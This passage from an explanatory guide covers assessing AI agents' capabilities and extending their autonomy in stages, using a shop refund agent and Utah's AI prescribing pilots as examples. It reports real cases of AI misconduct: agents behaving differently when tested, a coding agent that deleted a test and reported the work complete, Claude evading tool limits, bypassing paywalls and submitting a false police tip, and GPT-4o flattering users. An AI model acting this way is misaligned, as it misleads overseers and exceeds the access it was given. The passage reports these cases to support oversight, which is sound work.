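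The researchers also tested whether such descriptions help people. They recruited 108 participants online and analysed the answers of 84. Everyone read the rules of the game, then one group read descriptions of the keystrokes and the other read descriptions of six capabilities the program had found. For each of five pairs of pictures, participants chose from five options the sequence that would lead from the first picture to the second. The capability group was significantly faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers.

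This is direct evidence that people predict behaviour better from descriptions of abilities, but keystrokes are a weak baseline. A plan with a few large steps is shorter than one with many key presses, and the two groups had different answer options. The study didn't compare the descriptions with a few hours of watching the agent play, which is how most users would learn about it. The participants also didn't have to decide which tasks to trust the agent with.

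### The café robot, step by step

Both of these methods assume that an action always has the same result. Verma and colleagues dropped that assumption in the café robot paper, with a method called QACE (query-based autonomous capability estimation). At first, the user of the café robot knows only that the robot accepts a command called "pick-item", which takes a location and an item.

QACE works through the vocabulary one fact at a time. When it reaches the battery, it has three candidate preconditions. To compare them, it places the robot at a table with a soda can on it, with the robot's arm empty, and changes only the charge. The researchers illustrate the elimination with the robot's command for moving, and it works the same way for picking things up:

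| Candidate | Prediction with a charged battery | Prediction with a flat battery |
|---|---|---|
| The battery must have charge | Robot can carry out the command | Robot cannot |
| The battery must be flat | Robot cannot | Robot can carry out the command |
| The charge doesn't matter | Robot can carry out the command | Robot can carry out the command |
| **What the robot does** | **Carries out the command** | **Cannot carry it out** |

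The test with a charged battery eliminates the candidate that requires a flat one, and the test with a flat battery eliminates the candidate in which charge doesn't matter. That leaves only the correct precondition, which QACE keeps while it investigates the next fact.

QACE runs each test several times (five in the experiments) because a single run can be misleading. Even when every precondition holds, the robot picks up the can only 70% of the time, so the chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The simulator also has to distinguish a command that the robot can't carry out from one that it carries out without any effect. Otherwise, an unlucky attempt would look the same as a missing precondition.

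Once it has the preconditions and the possible effects, QACE estimates the probabilities by counting how often each effect occurred. The finished description lists the preconditions (an empty arm, a charged battery, and the robot and the item both at the location) and three possible outcomes:

| Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | The robot is holding the item, which is no longer at the location |
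| 0.2 | The battery has lost its charge |
| 0.1 | Nothing has changed |

These probabilities are estimates. With a vocabulary of five facts, each command occurs in at least ten tests, or 50 runs. If the preconditions held in all 50, the estimate of 0.7 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The "nothing has changed" outcome would also have about a 0.5% chance of never occurring and therefore being missing from the description.

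A café owner can use the description to work out success rates that it doesn't state. If nothing happens, the owner can repeat the command because all the preconditions still hold, but repeating it is useless once the battery goes flat. The chance that the robot eventually picks up the item without a recharge is therefore 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%. Clearing five items from a table on one charge would succeed only about 28% of the time, even if the robot moved and put things down perfectly. An owner who had watched two or three successful attempts would not suspect that the rate was so low.

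### Sound and complete descriptions

The café owner's calculation is right only if the description adds nothing false and leaves nothing out. Verma and colleagues define these two properties in terms of transitions, each consisting of a situation, a command and the resulting situation. A description is sound if the system can make every transition the description allows, and complete if the description allows every transition the system can make.

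If the description implied that the robot could pick up a can when its arm was already full, it would be unsound, and the owner would give the robot orders it couldn't carry out. If the description left out the possibility of a flat battery, it would be incomplete, and the owner would be surprised when the robot stopped in the middle of the café. An incomplete description is usually more dangerous for a user who wants to avoid harm, because the missing outcome may be the harmful one.

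QACE guarantees that the description is sound if the vocabulary contains some of the facts needed to describe the system's true behaviour, but complete only if it contains all of them. If the café's vocabulary has no word for "spilled", the robot could spill coffee in every test and the description would never mention it. Even a sound and complete description may have the wrong probabilities, which are certain to be right only if the program has unlimited runs and can tell the different effects apart.

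The experiments covered the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driving agent, a first-responder robot and a program that controls lifts. The researchers knew how each system truly behaved, and QACE's predicted probabilities were, on average, very close to the true ones. QACE learnt from a single problem with at most seven objects, and its descriptions still held in problems with twice as many. A rival method, GLIB, could handle four of the systems. On those four, QACE needed at most 4% as many observations as one version of GLIB to reach the accuracy at which that version stopped improving. GLIB did slightly better on the warehouse robot, which was simple enough to learn from a few observations.

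### Agents built on language models

All of those systems ran on planning software. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to agents that run on language models. Its program discovers capabilities for itself, handles uncertain outcomes, and allows preconditions that contain "or". For example, a cleaning robot might need to have its vacuum and be either charged or at the charger.

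The program keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic description of what the agent can do. Suppose a robot has picked up cans at the counter and the red table but failed at a high shelf. The pessimistic description covers only the counter and the red table, while the optimistic one covers everywhere except the shelf. The two descriptions differ on the blue table, so the program tests the robot there.

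It may take several tasks in a row to reach a situation in which the two descriptions disagree. The program finds a route by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of tasks and concentrates on the promising ones. In each situation s, the search chooses the task c with the highest value of

Q(s, c) + κ √(ln N(s) / N(s, c))

Q estimates how much the two descriptions' predictions will differ if the search chooses c. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited situation s, and N(s, c) is the number of times it chose c there. The second term is large for tasks the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling on one sequence too early, and κ sets the term's weight. After a thousand rounds of simulation, the program runs the chosen tasks on the real agent 25 times and updates both descriptions.

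Bramblett and colleagues tested agents that move through mazes, cook, stack blocks and respond to emergencies. One used GPT-4.1-mini to cross a seven-by-seven grid with locked doors, a key and lava. Another used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to choose the movements of a simulated robot arm. They also tested LAO*, a conventional planning program. The descriptions revealed some odd limits:

| Agent | Task | Finding |
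|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini in the maze | Go to the north-west quarter | Succeeded 10% of the time, and picked up a key and opened a door that it didn't need |
| GPT-4.1-mini in the maze | Fetch the blue key from the south-west quarter | Succeeded 80% of the time from the north-west, but failed when it started near the key |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the robot arm | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeded about 6% of the time, and picked up the whole tower 40% of the time |
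| LAO* | Put down block A | Always put it on block C if C was clear, and otherwise on block B |

Few people would guess that an agent can fetch a key from across the maze but not from nearby. Someone who tried only the longer route would probably conclude that the shorter one was safe. The success rates are out of date, since both models were small even by 2025 standards. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) found that the strongest language models at the time planned as well as dedicated planning software.

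The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the descriptions' predictions with new recordings of each agent. In the maze, the error was about 60% lower than for descriptions learnt from randomly chosen tasks. For the robot arm, it was only 20% lower, because the arm behaved so erratically that well-chosen questions helped less. In one block-stacking problem, random testing needed 19 times as many tasks to reach the same accuracy.

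The earlier descriptions were short because they assumed that an action works the same way for every object and place. QACE, for example, could describe "pick-item" once for all items and locations. This assumption also failed for the language-model agents. When Bramblett and colleagues tried general descriptions, these predicted badly because the maze agent could pick up the key in some quarters of the grid but not in others with the same connections. They had to describe each case separately. If a refund agent were equally uneven, a correct description of how it handles lamps might not hold for rugs.

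The program returns the pessimistic description, which assumes the agent can't do anything that hasn't been tested. It stops after 20 questions in a row that reveal nothing new, or when it reaches its time limit, which was 12 hours for the maze and two days for most other problems. Bramblett and colleagues prove that the description is correct if it agrees with the optimistic one, the vocabulary is adequate, and every possible outcome has occurred at least once. A user can't be sure of the last condition, because an outcome with a 1% probability has a 78% chance of not appearing in 25 runs.

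### What an office agent or chatbot lacks

Researchers have tested this approach on planning programs, games and simulated robots, but not on a refund agent or a general chatbot. The systems they tested meet four requirements that most office software meets only in part.

The program needs a simulator that it can reset to any earlier situation. For the refund agent, a copy of the order records and the payment account would provide much of this, since the program could restore both after every test. Customers are harder to simulate. The owner could have a language model play them, but the description would then be correct only for customers who write like that model. A chatbot that gives advice about a lease or a rash has no simulator, because the consequences depend on what the reader does next.

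The vocabulary has to consist of facts a program can check. A program can check many facts about refunds, such as whether the order has arrived, whether it is less than 30 days old, and whether the money went to the original card, but not whether a complaint is honest or a reply is tactful. A general chatbot mostly produces text, and the quality of text doesn't reduce to a list of yes-or-no facts.

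Even a good list of facts can become too long to test fully. Ten facts have 1,024 possible combinations, and testing each 25 times would take 25,600 runs. Twenty facts have more than a million combinations. The program doesn't need to test every combination if it can generalise from one to another, but the experiments with language models showed how unreliable that can be.

The methods also require the program to observe everything relevant about the situation. An office agent may be influenced by the wording of an email, an old conversation in its memory or a phone call that nobody recorded. If the vocabulary leaves out one of these influences, its effect looks random. Suppose the agent refuses refunds to all customers who write in capital letters and to no one else, and a tenth of the test emails are in capitals. The description would give refusal a probability of 0.1, which would be wrong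 for every customer. It would also be wrong on average if a larger share of customers began writing in capitals.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, point out that much of the research assumes an unchanging agent, and that this assumption fails when an agent learns or someone modifies it after deployment. If a chatbot's provider replaces the model during the questioning, the program will combine answers from two different systems into one description.

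An owner without this software can still use its central idea, which is to look for a test where two explanations would lead to different results. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a refund for a late parcel bought with a gift card. It may mishandle gift cards, or it may count the 30-day returns window from the order date instead of the delivery date. The owner can tell these apart by testing a late parcel bought with an ordinary card, which the agent would refuse only if it were counting from the order date. Another late parcel bought with a gift card wouldn't help, because the agent would refuse it under either explanation.

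### One language model exploring another

Language models can write questions about almost anything, without a simulator or a fixed vocabulary. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". In each round, the scientist receives some of its earlier tasks and proposes a new kind, with instructions and a way to mark the answer. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to earlier ones. Otherwise, the subject attempts the task several times, and the program records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds or a failure if it consistently fails.

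With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks, at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. In another task, it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but didn't replace "dog". If a shop's agent skipped the last of three instructions in the same way, and that instruction was to check for an earlier refund, it could refund a customer twice.

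Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marks mostly agreed with the reviewers' marks (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less so on very difficult tasks. Wrong marks were more often too generous than too harsh, which is more dangerous for a user because it makes failures look like abilities.

The Agent Interrogation Algorithm finishes when it has filled every blank, but this method has no such point of completion because there is no list of all the tasks a language model could attempt. After 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new. The results also depend on which model asks the questions. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over as scientist, it found 2,873 new tasks for the same GPT-4o, many of them more abstract or creative, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echoes. Lu and colleagues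 suggest using several scientists together, and they recommend using the method to supplement other tests, not replace them. They tried it only on single exchanges of text, so it hasn't been shown to work for an agent that looks up orders and moves money.

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), a language model has to work out how one particular black box behaves, which is closer to the Agent Interrogation Algorithm's task. On each turn, the model can make a query, test a hypothesis or stop. It judges for itself when it has enough evidence, so there is no guarantee that it has enough when it stops.

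A language model is most useful to the shop owner for writing awkward test cases. It could cheaply write a hundred refund requests designed to confuse the agent, and some would probably involve problems the owner hadn't thought of. The share the agent gets wrong would not be an estimate of its failure rate, because the requests are not a random sample of the shop's emails. The owner should also grade the agent's answers personally, or at least check a sample of the ones the model marked as correct.

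## Widening what the system may do in stages

The 598 trials that would support the shop's 0.5% limit take about ten hours to check. The jeweller would need 5,990 trials, which would take a hundred hours to check and fifteen months of refund requests to collect. Few businesses will put that much time into a system before it has done any work for them. Putting the agent to work under supervision takes less extra time, because the owner has to deal with each new refund anyway and checking the agent's proposal adds little work. The owner can then remove the supervision in steps as evidence builds up.

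Real use also shows what a trial on last year's emails can't, such as what the agent does when a customer disputes its decision, or when customers discover which excuses work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, concludes that an agent's independence depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests before deployment can't fully describe it.

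Agents may also behave differently in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The agents were working on long tasks when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the explanation was right or wrong. A shop's own test could just as easily make an agent look better than it is in use, and the owner would find out only by comparing the test results with real work.

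### Five stages and what should open each

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. The refund agent could go through five similar stages. The numbers below are for a shop with 400 refunds a month that can tolerate a failure rate of 0.5%.

| Stage | What the owner does | Evidence for moving to the next stage |
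|---|---|---|
| Copy: the agent works on copies of the order records and payment account | Compares its decisions with an answer key | 60 random old emails without an error (rules out a failure rate above 5%), and no second refund when a confirmation is lost |
| Suggestions only: the agent drafts a decision on each new email | Decides first, then reads the draft | 100 new emails without an error (3%) |
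| Action with approval: the agent prepares each refund and waits | Approves or rejects it | 598 proposals in a row without an error (0.5%), and proof that the owner notices errors |
| Action with later review: the agent pays at once | Checks every refund the same day | 400 more without an error (0.3% for the last two stages together) |
| Sampled review: the agent pays at once | Checks a random sample and every large or unusual refund | None, as this is the last stage |

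The early stages need less evidence because a person still checks each refund before any money is paid. An agent that gets 5% of refunds wrong would make 20 mistakes a month, but in the second stage these are only bad drafts. The largest step is from approval to later review, when refunds start to be paid before anyone has checked them, so that step requires the full 598. The owner should count every proposal in the order it arrives, and restart the count after changing the agent's instructions.

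In the second stage, the owner should decide before reading the agent's draft recommendation. An owner who reads it first may agree with a mistake, as the Boston Consulting Group experiment suggests, and would then count the mistake as a success.

The copy also has to be properly closed off, making it what engineers call a sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company checked its own sandboxes and found various configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. A shop owner could replace every customer's email address in the copy with their own, so that a stray email from the agent reaches only the owner. Sandboxes take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

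In the later stages, the owner should compare each refund with the order and the payment record rather than rely on the agent's summary. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour, examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. One agent, which had to convert a set of software tests to a new format, deleted a test it couldn't convert and then reported the conversion as complete. If a refund agent wrote "customer refunded in full" after a failed payment, an owner who read only its summaries would miss the error.

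### How limits reduce the evidence needed

The number of clean trials depends on how much an error costs and how many refunds the agent handles. By the rule of three,

clean trials ≈ 3 × refunds a month × loss per error / tolerable monthly loss

For the whole inbox, the formula gives 3 × 400 × 40 / 80, or 600 trials. Suppose the owner lets the agent act alone only on refunds up to $25, that these make up half the total, and that a mistake on one costs $10 on average. The owner then needs 3 × 200 × 10 / 80, or 75 trials, which would take an hour and a quarter to check. If the owner could also recover half the money lost to mistakes, 38 trials would be enough.

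A cap on the daily total limits the loss whatever the failure rate is. An agent with a hidden fault that affects fifty consecutive orders would probably pass a random trial. But if the payment system caps its refunds at $100 a day and the owner reviews them every evening, the fault can cost no more than $100 before the owner has a chance to find it.

The owner can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the payment system holds refunds until the next morning, a reviewer can still cancel a bad one that evening. Replies are harder to take back. In a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example. By that standard, every reply the refund agent sends is irreversible. The agent could wait to write to the customer until the refund has left the account,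 so that no customer is told of a refund that is later cancelled.

These limits have to be part of the payment system, not just the agent's instructions. If the Replit assistant had been able to read the live database but not change it, ignoring its instructions would have done no damage.

### When a system does more than its task

All the trials so far test whether the agent does its task correctly, but an agent can also competently do something that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case from the company's own tests and internal work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool.

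The best-documented case began on 18 July 2026. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the page's form to say that it might have information about a killing. A test that measured only whether Claude could complete web forms would have counted this as a success.

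CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. This review came far too late to limit the damage, because reviewing actions afterwards does so only while someone can still undo them.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. However, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company didn't publish how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had searched. The cases therefore don't show how often such behaviour happens. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour.

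Similar things happen in ordinary office work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three cases from inside the company in which an automatic check stopped Claude. In one, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to use a role with full control of the account. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the third, during a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs.

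In the first two cases, Claude met a difficulty or had a choice of methods, and picked one that completed the task but went beyond what the user had asked for. A refund agent with a $25 limit might similarly pay a $50 claim in two halves, so the owner should also set a limit per order. During the approval stage, it's worth reading the agent's full log, including any addresses it changed or people it contacted, as well as the refund it proposed.

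### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is using stages like these for AI systems that prescribe medicine. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

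The table shows what an error-free run at each stage would establish with 95% confidence. The sample of 20 a week is assumed for illustration.

| Stage | Patients checked | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 3% |
| Review afterwards | 400 | 0.75% |
| Both stages together | 500 | 0.6% |
| Weekly sample, after one week | 20 | 14% |
| Weekly sample, after a year | 1,040 | 0.3% |

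During the first stage, the physician can stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it. Even if the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before a doctor looked at it. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it wouldn't be for a blood thinner. Reaching the hundredth patient does not by itself show that the system is safe. If the physician had corrected five of the 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%.

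Even 500 patients without an error would be weak evidence that the system causes no rare harm. A severe mistake that affects one patient in a thousand has about a 61% chance of not occurring among the first 500. The figures also include only errors that a physician can see in the decision. If the patient didn't mention an allergy, the prescription may look sensible.

The weekly sample is mainly useful for noticing a large, sudden rise in errors. If the error rate jumped to 10%, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one error. If the rate rose only to 1%, the chance would be 18%.

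An earlier Utah pilot, which has already produced some results, lets an AI from the startup Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state kept the AI's permissions narrow. According to Axios's *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), 190 common drugs are eligible, a human doctor must write the first prescription, and painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs are excluded.

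Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a review in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, instead sets the first threshold at 250 renewals *of each class of drug*, followed by a random sample of about 10%. If there were ten equally common classes and physicians checked 250 renewals in total, each class would get only 25, and finding no errors would not rule out an error rate of 11% in any one class. With 250 renewals for each class, that figure falls to 1.2%. Similarly, a shop owner who has checked 598 refunds, nearly all for late parcels, has learnt little about refunds for damaged goods.

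Fierce Healthcare reports in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second physician sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disagreements.

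The sample was small and the data came from the physicians themselves, but the results illustrate two difficulties in supervising an AI. First, the AI isn't always wrong when it disagrees with the reviewer, so the owner needs a written policy to settle disputed refunds. Second, agreement with the AI's approvals doesn't show whether it was right in the 28% of cases where it didn't recommend renewal. A refund agent could be right about every refund it pays and still turn away customers who are entitled to one, so the owner has to check a sample of refusals too.

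The pilots remain contested. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department describes such pilots as controlled 12-month trials for gathering evidence and stresses that they are not an endorsement of the technology.

### How people extend trust in practice

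Most users widen an agent's permissions as they get used to it, without following written stages. Anthropic's autonomy study measured this in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

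Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic notes. The company also found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

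Some of this growing trust seems justified. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. Programmers can also run a program to see whether it works before releasing it, while the shop owner has no equivalent test for a reply to an angry customer.

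People who keep approving each action may not be reading what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people check the requests, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

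The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so a shop owner would probably be more careful with their own money. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic check as a replacement for approvals. Still, the decline over a session is easy to understand, because if an agent is right 99.5% of the time, an owner who approves everything without reading will almost always be right and has little reason to start reading.

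Inattention also weakens the evidence from the approval stage. If the owner caught only 13.6% of errors, 598 proposals with no error found would support an error rate limit of 3.7% instead of 0.5%. That could mean 15 bad refunds a month and a loss of almost $600. The owner can measure their attention as Anthropic did, by having an employee slip 20 wrong proposals into the queue over a few weeks, set up so that approving one issues no refund. An owner who catches all 20 can be 95% confident of missing no more than 14% of such errors, and the limit after 598 proposals with no error found would be about 0.6%.

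### What approvals cost

Approving 400 refunds a month at a minute each takes the owner six hours and 40 minutes, and customers have to wait for their money. If the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, careful approval prevents 20 errors and saves $800, or $120 for each hour of the owner's time. If the failure rate is 0.5%, the same work saves $80, or $12 an hour. Approving every refund is therefore worth the time while the failure rate is high or unknown, but becomes a poor use of time once the evidence shows that the rate is low.

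An automatic check can take over some of the work. Anthropic's check, a separate program that reviews each action before Claude takes it, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the program had allowed, so using both would have caught 943. Among real-world sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

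The check still missed one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People seem more willing to review a decision when it is substantial. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. If a storm delays deliveries, the shop owner could approve one plan to refund postage on every order from that week instead of approving forty small refunds, and keep individual approvals for a $200 claim or a request to pay a different card.

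## Why behaviour changes after deployment

The shop owner's 598 clean refund proposals are evidence only about the system that made them, but the owner often can't keep that system unchanged. Lee and colleagues point out that another company may maintain the model and update it without notice.

A product's name is a poor guide to whether its behaviour has changed. ChatGPT has run on many models, and one model name can cover several sets of weights. Companies that sell models to developers through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, typically offer version-pinned endpoints, which are supposed to keep serving the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists changes that can still happen behind such an endpoint, including further training, compression, edited instructions and new hardware.

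| Cause | What changes | Name and version label |
|---|---|---|
| New or further-trained weights | The numbers fixed in training | Often the same in a chat product; a pinned version should keep the old weights |
| Compressed weights | How precisely the provider stores those numbers | Can stay the same |
| Serving software or hardware | How computers carry out the model's calculations | Same |
| Hidden instructions and default settings | What the model reads first, and how long it reasons | Model name the same; an app's own version number may change |
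| Routing | Which server or model answers | Same, though some products notify the user |
| Filters | Which requests the model may answer | Same |
| Tools | What the agent can look up or do | Same |
| Memory | What the agent has stored from earlier work | Same |
| The world | The tasks and the right answers | Same |

### New weights under an old name

A model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it on examples of good responses. Next, they have it write its own responses, score them with several reward signals, and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and changing the signals' relative importance changes what the model learns.

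Suppose a customer makes a claim that the policy excludes. A polite refusal scores 9 for correctness and 5 for customer approval, while a promise to refund scores 7 and 9. If correctness counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the refusal scores higher, at 8.2 to 7.4. If the two count equally, the promise scores higher, at 8 to 7, and training pushes the model towards promising refunds.

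An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check.

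OpenAI's routine tests of an update to GPT-4o looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them. Its release process had no test for flattery. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, edited the model's hidden instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The model's behaviour changed three times in less than a week, while its name remained GPT-4o. OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

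Training meant for one group of users can also affect others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that unintentionally favoured mentions of such creatures. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in its other responses.

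During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in responses written without the Nerdy instructions as in those written with them. Some of the model's own responses, including ones that mentioned goblins, were then used as training examples, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit even though it never offered the personality. Mentions of goblins do a shop no harm, but if a provider rewarded generosity in a chat companion, the same mechanism could make a refund agent too generous.

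### The same weights run differently

A model can also behave differently without any new training. For each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, it calculates a score, z. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token. Suppose the refund agent gives "approve" a score of 2.00 and "refuse" a score of 1.98. At a temperature of 1, it approves 50.5% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the higher score, so it always approves, but if the score for "approve" fell by 0.03, it would always refuse.

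Compression can cause small shifts like this. Providers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, either by rounding its weights so that they take up less memory (quantization) or by removing some of them (pruning). Most choices between tokens aren't close enough for compression to change them, but one different word early in a reply can alter everything after it. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers might quietly switch to compressed versions to save money, though they present this only as a possibility.

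Scores also vary slightly for technical reasons. The computers process several customers' requests together, and the other requests in the batch can affect the result. Successive requests may also go to different processors. If an owner gets two different answers to the same email, the system has not necessarily been updated.

Faults in the serving software can do much more damage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025. One began with a rounding mismatch between calculations that used 16-bit numbers and others that used 32-bit numbers. These calculations could give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the best token from consideration.

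Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. This bug was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which could return badly wrong results depending on how many requests the computers were handling together and how the model was set up. A user could send the same prompt twice and get a good answer only once.

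Another fault, a configuration error, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still be right. A refund agent might not be able to recover if the wrong token were a digit in a payment.

### Routing and filters

Large providers run a model on many servers, and some products use several models, so software decides where each request goes. Anthropic's third fault was in this software. From 5 August, the software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents, which gave worse responses. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

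The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected more than the average suggests. Suppose every conversation has six messages and 16% of messages go to the wrong server. If the software chose a server afresh for each message, about 65% of conversations would contain at least one bad reply, usually among several good ones. If every follow-up went to the same server as the first message, 16% of conversations would be bad from beginning to end and the rest would be fine. Some users would then correctly report a serious decline, while others would correctly report no change.

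For customers who used Sonnet 4 through other companies, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two shops with the same model and instructions could therefore have seen different results because they bought access from different companies.

Providers also redirect requests on purpose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate can vary between businesses, so a shop that sells pesticides might trigger a filter every day even if a stationer never does.

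The filters then changed twice in about six weeks. Amazon researchers found a way around the hacking filter, so Anthropic trained a new one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower biology filter, which cut redirected biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. Redirected requests now went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. These changes made Fable 5 less useful to some programmers and more useful to people with questions about their blood tests, but neither announcement describes a change to the model's weights.

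### Hidden instructions and default settings

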